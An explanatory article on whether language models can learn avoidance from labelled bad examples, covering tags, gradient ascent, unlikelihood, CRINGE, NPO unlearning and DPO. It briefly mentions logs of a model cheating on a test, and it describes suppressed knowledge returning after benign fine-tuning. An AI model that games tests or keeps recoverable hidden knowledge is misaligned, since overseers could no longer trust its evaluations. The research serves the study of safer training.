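# Can a model learn what not to do from labelled examples of wrong or harmful behaviour?

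## How a model is told that an example is bad

In language model training, a negative example is text or behaviour that developers show a model as something it should not produce. Developers have many such examples, including wrong answers to mathematics problems, abusive comments, code with a security flaw, and logs of a model cheating on a test. Each comes with a label, which is whatever marks the example as bad, from a numerical penalty to a sentence of warning.

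A model trained on labelled examples of bad behaviour may avoid that behaviour, identify it when asked but still produce it, or produce it more readily than before. The outcome depends in good part on where the label appears in the training procedure.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

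Training uses text that already exists. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the real token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss a little. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true or decent, so either way the real token becomes more probable after that stretch of text. Other tokens become less probable there, because the probabilities must add up to one.

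Pretraining applies this loss to trillions of tokens, starting from random weights, and produces a model that can continue almost any document, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer can be a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or a program that checks the answer. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment.

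*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists three stages that current open models go through after pretraining: fine-tuning on prompts and responses, then training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) notes that models are normally trained on negative examples only in the final phase, after pretraining and fine-tuning.

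One formula covers all the stages, and it makes the position of the label easy to see. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write every update to the weights as a sum over tokens, where each token contributes

coefficient × (the change in weights that makes this token more probable here)

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already compared training methods by this coefficient. Its sign determines whether training makes a token more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token, so, as Wang and colleagues write, "every token is reinforced equally, regardless of quality", including the tokens in false statements.

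### Four places for a label

The most direct way to mark an example as bad is to multiply its loss by a negative coefficient, so that training makes the tokens of the bad text less probable in their context. This doesn't specify which tokens should become more probable instead. Setting the coefficient to zero is the same as deleting the example, which developers call filtering. The label is then used before training starts, and the model is never trained on the bad text.

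A developer can also mark an answer as bad by pairing it with a better answer to the same prompt. Training then widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Here "bad" means worse than this particular alternative, and only the order within the pair shows which answer is which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that order is missing. In one of its examples, either the a-items are all good and the b-items all bad, or the reverse. A single item known to be good would settle which rule is right, but even an endless stream of unordered pairs, a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and so on, fits both rules equally well.

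In reinforcement learning the label is the reward, and a low reward does not always directly lower an answer's probability. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the program uses that number as the coefficient. Wrong answers then have no direct effect on the model, and they become less likely only because right answers become more likely. Most methods therefore subtract some expected score from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage, as the coefficient. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) builds its common formula for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning around the advantage. If a model writes eight answers and two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing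 from them.

The fourth place to put the label is the text itself. Before the bad passage, the developer adds a tag, a warning or an instruction that asks for something bad, then trains with the ordinary loss. The coefficient stays at 1, so unlike the other methods, this one makes the bad text more likely. The training program processes the label like any other tokens in the context.

### A corpus with tags

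Suppose a corpus contains one hundred answers to one kind of question. Eighty are good, each preceded by the tag GOOD, and twenty are bad, each preceded by the tag BAD. A model with the lowest possible loss on this corpus fits it exactly, so its probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

The trained model answers badly 0% of the time after GOOD and 100% of the time after BAD. Before training, it might have produced one of those bad answers once in a thousand attempts, so training has created a context in which it always gives answers that were once rare.

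If the model writes its own tag, it writes GOOD with probability 0.8 and BAD with probability 0.2, then gives an answer that matches the tag. Its rate of bad answers is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 20%, the same as if it had trained on the same hundred answers without tags. The rate falls only when somebody uses the tags, by putting GOOD in front of each answer or by preventing the model from writing BAD.

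In the remaining case, the model goes straight from question to reply with no tag. The corpus has no example of this, so two models could fit all hundred answers exactly, with identical losses, even if one replies well whenever the tag is missing and the other replies badly. What an actual model does without a tag depends on what it learned elsewhere and how it generalises.

This gap has come up in real pretraining with control tags. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) left 1% of sentences untagged and found that this slightly improved the model's general ability. They guessed that untagged text would otherwise be unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged text. In the small corpus, leaving some answers untagged would also determine how the model replies without a tag, though perhaps not in the way one wants. If those answers are chosen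 at random, a model that fits the data exactly gives bad replies 20% of the time when there is no tag, compared with 0% if only good answers are untagged.

A paragraph warning of a security hole in the code below it works the same way in the loss as a short tag. Ordinary training still makes the code more probable after the paragraph. A person who reads the warning takes it as advice about what to do in future. A model might learn to treat it that way too, by generalising from other text about warnings, but the loss does not require this.

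Hamdan and Yuret showed that training on wrong answers makes such answers more likely when nothing in the text labels them as wrong. They trained an add-on to Mistral-7B, an open model, with the ordinary loss on wrong answers to school science questions. On questions outside the training set, this add-on, which they call the negative head, made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct answers less likely. It became useful only through a step outside training, in which the researchers scored each answer choice with a second, positively trained version of the model and subtracted the negative head's score. Their subtraction served as the label that marked the negative head's answers as bad. The method works for choosing among given answers, but the researchers say it does not easily extend to generating text, so they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

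### Recognising and avoiding

Choosing the right answer from a list requires a model to recognise wrong or harmful outputs when asked. Avoidance means not producing such outputs in situations that invite them, including situations unlike those in training. A model that can recognise these outputs will not necessarily avoid them.

Suppose each tag in the corpus of a hundred answers is moved from the front of its answer to the back, and a model again fits the data exactly. It now writes a bad answer 20% of the time and tags every one BAD, so it recognises bad answers perfectly but does not avoid writing them. With the tag in front, training fits the probability of the text given the label; with the tag behind, it fits the probability of the label given the text. Neither directly tells the model how often to write bad text. A developer could use the second model as a filter, discarding every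 answer that it tags BAD. That is a good use of recognition, but the filter only removes bad answers after the model has written them.

There is a theoretical link between the two abilities, and it runs mostly one way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing valid text with a yes/no task they call Is-It-Valid. The task draws half its items from valid text and half at random from the set of possible errors, and the model sorts them by its own probabilities: it counts an item as valid if it gives that item more than 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Their result for a pretrained model is

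error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid items, E is the number of invalid ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The paper argues that δ is small after pretraining. V/E is also small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that makes mistakes on 10% of items when sorting them into valid and invalid should write errors at least about 20% of the time, even if its training text contained none.

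The inequality sets a lower bound on how often a model writes errors. A model that cannot tell valid text from errors will write some, but if it sorts the two perfectly, the bound is zero and it could still write any amount of bad text. This sorting also differs from recognition in the everyday sense, because the sorter in the proof compares the model's probabilities with a threshold and does not involve asking the model anything. The theorem therefore allows a model to answer "is this true?" well and still assign high probability to falsehoods.

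Showing that a model has learned to avoid something therefore requires evidence from what it writes under conditions that differ from training. Four tests recur in the cases below.

- **New prompts.** Does the avoidance hold for requests of kinds that the training examples did not cover, and for prompts that an opponent has picked? Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would draw bad output from theirs. Over ten rounds the bad output kept increasing, with no clear levelling off, under every one of the feedback methods they tried, though most of the resulting models held up much better than one trained without feedback.
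- **Label absent.** What does the model do when nobody supplies the tag, the warning or the instruction that was there in training? In the small corpus this is the case that the data leave open.
- **Label reworded.** If BAD becomes "incorrect", or a warning turns up in different words, does the behaviour change with the meaning or only with the exact tokens? A model that responds to one string of characters has learned a switch.
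- **Further training.** Does the avoidance survive later fine-tuning on something unrelated? Large models hold on to their pretraining data stubbornly, so a behaviour that has stopped appearing may still be there to bring back.

Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a model will pass the others. For example, a model can answer new prompts flawlessly when GOOD precedes every answer, but fail without it.

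### Why have bad examples at all

To avoid these problems, a developer might delete the bad examples and train only on the good ones. In the corpus of a hundred answers, a model that exactly fits the eighty good ones gives bad answers 0% of the time, without needing a tag. The difficulty is with questions the good examples don't cover. For example, a customer-service assistant's good transcripts might never show it giving out another customer's address. If no caller in them sounds official, they fit both the rule "never give out an address" and the rule "give it out if the caller sounds official". More transcripts of the same sort will not show which rule the assistant should follow.

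The computer scientist E. Mark Gold formalized this worry in 1967. In his setting, a language is a set of strings. A learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language and never changes its guess again, even if it can't detect that it has succeeded.

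For example, suppose all strings are made only of the letter a. The language L₁ contains just "a", L₂ contains "a" and "aa", L₃ adds "aaa", and so on. Another language, L∞, contains all such strings. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection like this from good examples alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the argument by imagining a teacher who shows "a" again and again until the learner names L₁. The learner must do so eventually, or it fails on L₁. The teacher then mixes in "aa" until the learner names L₂, then "aaa", and so on. If the learner keeps changing its answer forever, it sees every string in L∞ but never settles on L∞, so it fails to learn L∞. If it gets stuck at some step, the teacher keeps showing strings from the language it never names, so it fails to learn that language.

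Labelled errors remove the problem. The learner guesses L∞ until it sees a string marked as wrong, and after that it guesses the language whose longest string is one letter shorter than the shortest marked string. Say the true language is L₃. If "aaaaaa" arrives marked wrong, the learner guesses L₅. When "aaaa" arrives marked wrong, it guesses L₃ and is right from then on. Gold's other result, as Li and colleagues restate it, is that a learner that sees every string with a correct label can identify any language in any countable collection. Good examples alone cannot contradict a guess that allows too much, because that guess also allows every permitted string.

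Johnson lists ways in which psychologists and linguists have read too much into the theorem. It applies to collections of languages, not to a single language, which a learner could be hard-wired to name. Whether a collection can be learned does not depend on how complicated its languages are. An infinite collection is easy if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first sentence identifies the language. The theorem also holds for every possible learner, so no amount of memory or clever bias helps with a collection that it shows to be unlearnable. A pretrained model starts with strong biases about which rules are likely. If those biases exclude rules that allow too much, good examples may be enough. Whether they do is an open empirical question, and there is some evidence that they do not always. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned on only correct science answers, the correct answers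 became more likely, but plausible wrong answers became only slightly less likely.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's setting to falsehoods in model output. Here, a language is the set of all true statements in some possible world. A detector sees true statements one by one, can check what the model under test is able to output, and must eventually decide correctly, and for good, whether everything the model outputs is true. The paper's first theorem is that a detector exists for a collection of languages exactly when Gold's learner does, so detecting falsehoods from true statements alone is as hard as identifying the language.

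The strings of a's show why. Let the model under test output every such string. If the truth is L∞ the model is faultless, and if the truth is any of the smaller languages it is not. The teacher shows "a" until the detector declares a fault, as it must if the truth is L₁. Then the teacher adds "aa" until the detector declares a fault again, and so on up. In the end the detector has seen every string, so the truth was L∞ all along, and it has raised a false alarm infinitely many times. (The paper's own illustration is less happy. It uses the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so forth, and states that no detector exists for that collection. One does. The smallest number seen so far eventually gives the right answer, which makes the collection identifiable, and the paper's own theorem then supplies the detector.)

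Their second theorem is that detection is always possible with labelled errors, for every countable collection. In the short proof, the detector goes through the statements marked false and checks whether the model outputs any of them. Any false statement the model can output eventually appears in the list, so the detector catches it.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It is some support, but the proof relies heavily on the labels. The detector does not generalise. It needs the specific error in question to appear with a label, and the theorem assumes a list on which every possible statement eventually appears, correctly labelled. Developers have a finite number of labels, some of them wrong. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs, how much computation it takes and whether the result holds with noisy labels.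 The theorem also covers only the detection of errors, which does not by itself change the model that makes them.

The theory reaches a different conclusion about avoidance. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan on a learner that only has to produce new valid strings, without naming the language. For any countable collection of infinite languages, this is possible from good examples alone. Suppose the valid numbers are the multiples of some unknown number, and 12 has appeared as a good example. Then 24, 36 and 48 are also valid, whatever the unknown number is. A generator can keep producing multiples of 12 forever without making an error or knowing the rule.

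It will also never write 14, even if 14 is fine, because it avoids errors by staying close to what it has already seen. According to the work that Kalai and colleagues review, this trade-off is general: for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A sufficiently cautious model can avoid invalid output without negative examples. Their more specific use is to let a learner start with a broad guess and narrow it, as the learner of the a-strings did, whereas a learner with only good examples has to expand gradually from what it has seen.

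## Penalising the words of a bad example

Gradient ascent multiplies the usual training loss on a bad example by −1, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text. It needs only the bad text, but it damages the model if it goes on for long. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to keep the penalty while limiting the damage.

### Where the probability goes

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each with its own logit. One is bad, one is good, and the third, which the model gives the highest probability, might be fine, bland or a different mistake.

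One reversed step of size 1 lowers the bad answer's logit by 1 − p, where p is its probability. It raises every other answer's logit by that other answer's probability.

| | Bad | Good | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Change in logit | −0.92 | +0.02 | +0.90 |
| Probability after | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.977 |

The bad answer's probability falls by about four fifths, as intended, but the good answer's falls by more than half. The good answer's logit rises slightly, but the third answer's rises much more, and the probabilities have to add up to one. A second step gives probabilities of 0.002, 0.0035 and 0.9945.

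Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that it gets worse as the penalised answer gets rarer. If the three probabilities start at 0.001, 0.02 and 0.979, the same step lowers the good answer from 0.02 to 0.0078, a larger side effect even though the penalised answer had almost no probability to remove. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a softmax without a language model, and proposes taking smaller steps when the penalised answer is already rare.

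In a real model the answers share weights, so making one less likely also makes similar ones less likely. Training usually includes good examples too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether the one-step picture holds over a whole training run. They collected the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured whether the negative part of each update moved the model towards those answers. When training used only penalties, it did so throughout, so the penalties in effect determined which answers replaced the penalised ones. In reinforcement learning, which also includes positive updates, they found no such consistent movement, and the negative updates mostly limited the effect of the positive ones. The three-answer sum is therefore a better guide to penalties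 used alone than to mixed training.

### Unlikelihood and CRINGE

A second problem with reversed training is that it pushes hardest on an answer the model has almost stopped giving. The bad logit falls by 1 − p at each step, and this approaches 1 as p approaches zero. The reversed loss, log p, has no lowest value, so training can go on changing the weights indefinitely without further improving what the model writes.

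Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, used a different penalty:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

This penalty reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. A step of size 1 lowers the bad logit by p instead of 1 − p, so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. In the three-answer example, one step gives probabilities of 0.069, 0.019 and 0.912, so the good answer still loses a little probability.

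The researchers wanted to reduce repetition, a serious fault in language models of the time. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable word. In its continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The program labelled negative examples automatically, treating each word already in the passage as one unless it was the actual next word. Penalising these words alongside the ordinary loss reduced repeats to 28%. The researchers then had the model write its own continuations and penalised the words in any repeated sequence. After 1,500 of these further updates, the rate was 5.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted real text. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's continuations to the original's 82% of the time. Much of the gain came from penalising repetition in the model's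 own writing, rather than words it might have repeated in text written by people.

Later that year, *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the loss to dialogue that people had labelled as contradictory, and coherence improved. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) applies the same loss to a parser, penalising any of the 32 most probable next tokens that would break the grammar. The paper contrasts this with masking, which removes those tokens from the calculation during training, so they have no effect on the weights. A model trained with masking therefore doesn't learn to avoid them and still needs the mask when in use.

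Unlikelihood doesn't specify what should replace the bad token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, added a replacement chosen by the model. For each token of a bad reply, the program draws an alternative from the model's most probable tokens, excluding the bad one, and makes the two compete:

CRINGE loss = log(1 + e^(bad logit − alternative logit))

The loss is large when the bad token has the higher logit and shrinks towards zero as the alternative's logit rises above it. In the three-answer example, the program would draw the third answer about 98% of the time and the good one about 2%. The method therefore depends on the alternatives the model rates most likely being decent, an assumption that Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge.

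A 400-million-parameter chatbot was trained on toxic comments, and separately on contradictory replies. In a repeated version of the training, the chatbot writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training starts again with these replies added to the data.

| Training | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
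| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% probably overstates the model's safety, because the classifier that scored the safety test had also labelled the training replies. A separate toxicity detector did support the ranking, though. Some of the safe replies were odd. The CRINGE model answered one obscene message with sympathy and then "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." The test messages also came from the same collection of Wikipedia comments as some of the training data, so they are only a weak test of how the model handles new situations. On a third task, general conversation with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, CRINGE barely beat unlikelihood. Repeating the CRINGE training lowered the score on unfamiliar topics from 18.4 to 17.8, which the researchers suspected was due to overfitting.

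All these losses have trouble with longer bad examples, because most of the text in them is fine. A failed mathematics solution can contain pages of sound algebra. *Pivot-SD* (2026) therefore applies unlikelihood only at a few selected tokens in a failed solution.

### Fading the penalty against a reference

Much of the recent work on penalties comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. The usual aims are to protect privacy, respect copyright or remove dangerous knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the text would achieve this but costs too much, so developers tried gradient ascent.

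Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, general ability dropped quickly to zero, and the model ended up writing gibberish. In the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, the best result came at the sixth update. Stopping early can help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

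Their alternative, negative preference optimisation or NPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the penalties began. If p is the current probability of the bad text and p_ref its probability under the frozen copy, the loss is

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

where β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. They derived it from a loss for preference pairs by dropping the preferred answer. It can't go below zero. Its update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

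W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start, p equals p_ref, so the weight W is 1 and the first step is exactly a reversed step. In the three-answer example, it does the same harm to the good answer. That step lowers the bad answer's probability from 0.08 to 0.014, which reduces the weight to 0.30 with β = 1 but only to 0.91 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. The weight limits how far training can diverge, but the squeeze remains while the penalty is active.

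| Method | Fall in the bad logit per step | First step in the example | As p approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | 0.92 | approaches 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.08 | approaches 0 |
| CRINGE | p / (p + alternative's probability) | 0.08, against the third answer | approaches 0 |
| NPO | W × (1 − p) | 0.92 | approaches 0 |

For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, they counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one retrained without the authors to be forgotten. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors met this standard while keeping most of the model's general ability.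 It also met the standard at 50% and 90% when the balance between NPO and ordinary training was tuned.

When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the NPO model wrote a fluent sentence of the right form with the wrong facts. That counts as success for unlearning, because a model never trained on that author would also guess. But if a developer penalised a false statement to make a model more truthful, the same result would replace one false statement with another.

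Even when the goal is unlearning, penalising a text does not fully reproduce the behaviour of a model that never saw it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far the outputs of models after unlearning were from those of a model retrained without the text. On TOFU, the distance was 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO, which penalise the text, and about 0.1 for methods that try to undo the original training, for example by subtracting the change it made to the weights.

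### Learning a password from its penalty

To give a string an unusually low probability, a model must distinguish it from similar strings. If the string appears only in penalised examples, the model has to store information about it from those examples. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later use that information to write the string.

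He used random passwords, each 16 tokens long and drawn from an alphabet of 26 tokens, so that no model could know them in advance. There were 2,560 "negative" passwords, each repeated 60 times in the training data. Pythia-160M, a small open model, went through three phases:

1. Ordinary training on 8,192 other random passwords, each after the word "regular". The model learned the format and gave each of the 26 tokens about the same chance.
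2. Training on pairs, again after "regular", with a random password as the preferred answer and a negative password as the rejected one. The model memorised the negative passwords and made them extremely improbable.
3. Ordinary training to write 95% of the negative passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued. The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared after "reverse".

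Roger then measured the probability the model gave those 128 passwords after "reverse". The model had seen them only in examples that penalised it for writing them. Blind guessing gives each correct token a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. Over eight runs, the model's average was 13% higher than chance, or about 4.3%. This figure comes from the best moment in phase 3, which biases it upwards, so he scored fresh random passwords the same way. Those came out slightly below chance, so the bias doesn't explain the result.

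The 13% gain is per token. Over 16 tokens it compounds to a factor of about seven. That raises the odds of guessing a whole password from about one in 4 × 10²² to one in 6 × 10²¹, which is still far too low for anyone to break in by guessing.

The effect was also fragile. It appeared in only some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the negatives. It required the two different prefixes and half of the network's layers to be frozen in phase 2. (The paper's method section lists the second half as frozen, but its results section lists the first.) Above all, it required phase 3, in which Roger explicitly trained the model to write most of the text he had penalised. A developer would rarely do that on purpose, but it could happen by accident if the penalised examples contained something useful, such as a correct function found nowhere else in the training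 data, and later training rewarded the model for using it.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does in practice. Part of the risk exists even without phase 3, because the passwords are already in the weights after phase 2. Roger points out that someone who can see the model's token probabilities could look for suspiciously improbable tokens. The risk is greatest for information a model couldn't have got elsewhere, such as a leaked password or a security hole in the developer's own code, so deleting examples that contain such secrets is safer than penalising them. The risk hardly applies to insults or bad arithmetic, which a pretrained model can produce anyway.

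### Bad outputs too rare to penalise

The methods so far start with a collection of bad texts. Reinforcement learning instead penalises bad outputs that the model writes during training, so the examples become rarer as training succeeds. Once a bad output appears only once in a million attempts, training almost never samples it and so can almost never lower its probability directly. At that rate, a model that answers billions of queries would still fail thousands of times.

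Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a second model to write text that scores badly but that the main model is still relatively likely to produce. They then trained the main model with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own outputs, and used plain gradient ascent to make the second model's outputs less likely. The squeeze is worst for rare outputs, so the method relies on the ordinary reinforcement learning to keep the rest of the main model's behaviour stable.

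In a toy test, a small model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly and then stalled. With the second model's help, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, and the average reward was nearly the same. The researchers also tried the method on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using a mix of ordinary and hostile prompts. It produced fewer very low-scoring outputs for a given average performance. It also seemed to help against an automated attack, but they tested that on only ten prompts.

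"Bad" in these larger tests meant a very low score from the same reward model used in training, so the results can't show whether the model avoids harms that the reward model misses. The main model also got only half as many updates as the models it was compared with, to offset the computation used to run the second model. This worked because training had nearly converged. In settings where it hadn't, standard training with the full number of updates did better. The method also produces a second model trained to generate the worst outputs it can find, and Zhao and colleagues note that leaking this model would be dangerous if it were capable.

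### Suppressed text can come back

Training a model to give a text low probability can hide the information in it without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger trained models to unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained each model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest, which it could not have worked out from the ones it was shown. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy for facts learned in pretraining. The unlearning methods that failed this test included gradient ascent combined with training on text the model should keep.

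*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows a simple version of this in very small networks trained to stop reporting one feature of their input. In some of them, restoring one saved number, the bias on that output, brought the detector back. Stronger suppression tends to damage the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and found that they tended either to leave the removed knowledge recoverable or to do too much damage to the model.

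These tests try to recover the text deliberately, but for developers who often fine-tune their models, it matters more whether harmless training can bring it back by accident. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that it can, and that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make a model forget ten TOFU authors, including their full names. Then they fine-tuned it either on other facts about those authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The other facts brought back nothing, but a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought back the forgotten names. The pattern was the same with NPO.

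Their explanation is that the penalised examples all had the same structure, so the penalty fell partly on the phrasing "The full name of the author is…", and any harmless text phrased that way could undo it. When they paraphrased the examples into varied forms before unlearning, the names were much less likely to return, forgetting was faster, and the model lost less of its general ability.

A model's behaviour straight after the penalty only partly predicts whether the text will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was inside each unlearned model before any retraining. Models with higher scores needed far fewer updates to recover it (a rank correlation of −0.70). Some link between accessibility and recovery remained (+0.33) after controlling for how well each model appeared to have forgotten and how much general ability it had kept.

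## Pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one

A penalty lowers the probability of a bad answer but doesn't specify what should replace it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, so every bad example comes with a better alternative. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and developers of open models now use it routinely.

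### The loss depends on the gap

Before DPO, developers with such pairs usually trained a reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores without moving the model too far from where it started. For any reward, the ideal result of that procedure has a known form. Each answer's new probability is its original probability times e^(reward/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

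reward = β × log(p/p_ref) + a constant for the prompt

Here p is the answer's probability under the model in training, and p_ref its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The constant then cancels, and the developer can train on the pairs directly, without a reward model. If G is p/p_ref for the preferred answer and B is p/p_ref for the rejected one, then

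margin = β × (log G − log B)

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

At the start G and B are both 1, so the margin is zero. Each update raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight on both, β/(1 + e^margin). This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues kept the weight constant instead, the model could degenerate.

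Only the ratio of G to B enters the loss, so the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.10 and β is 0.1, a common setting. If training raises the preferred answer's probability to 0.40 and leaves the rejected answer's at 0.10, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. If training instead lowers the preferred answer's probability to 0.05 and the rejected answer's to 0.001, the loss falls further, to 0.517.

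Because the gap between the two answers is measured in logarithms, a model can easily widen it by making the rejected answer less likely. Reducing the rejected answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 widens the gap as much as doubling the preferred answer's from 0.10 to 0.20. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate training for this reason. If both answers lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it.

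### Preferring No to Never

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. If each token's logit could be adjusted independently, a DPO step on one-token answers would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred answer's probability would not fall. In a real model, the logits are linked because they all depend on the hidden vector, a list of numbers the network computes from the text so far. Each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden vector and the token's own vector, so changing the hidden vector changes every logit at once.

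With one-token answers, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred answer No has the vector (−2, 1), the rejected answer Never has (−3, 0), and Yes has (2, 1). No minus Never is (1, 1). Adding this to the hidden vector changes the logit of No by −1, of Never by −3 and of Yes by +3. The gap between No and Never widens, as the loss requires, but Yes gains most. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises No's logit, so the net change depends on which effect is larger.

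To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | included Yes |
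| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | included yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | included No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

The fall in the last row is the largest but does no harm, because the replacements mean the same as the preferred token. Displacement was dangerous when the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning, because subtracting one from the other removed much of what they shared.

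For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors. They add up the vectors at every position of the preferred answer to get P, do the same for the rejected answer to get R, and compute

score = P·R − P·P

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points along the scale. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not usefully predict these changes in probability.

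### Training towards refusals

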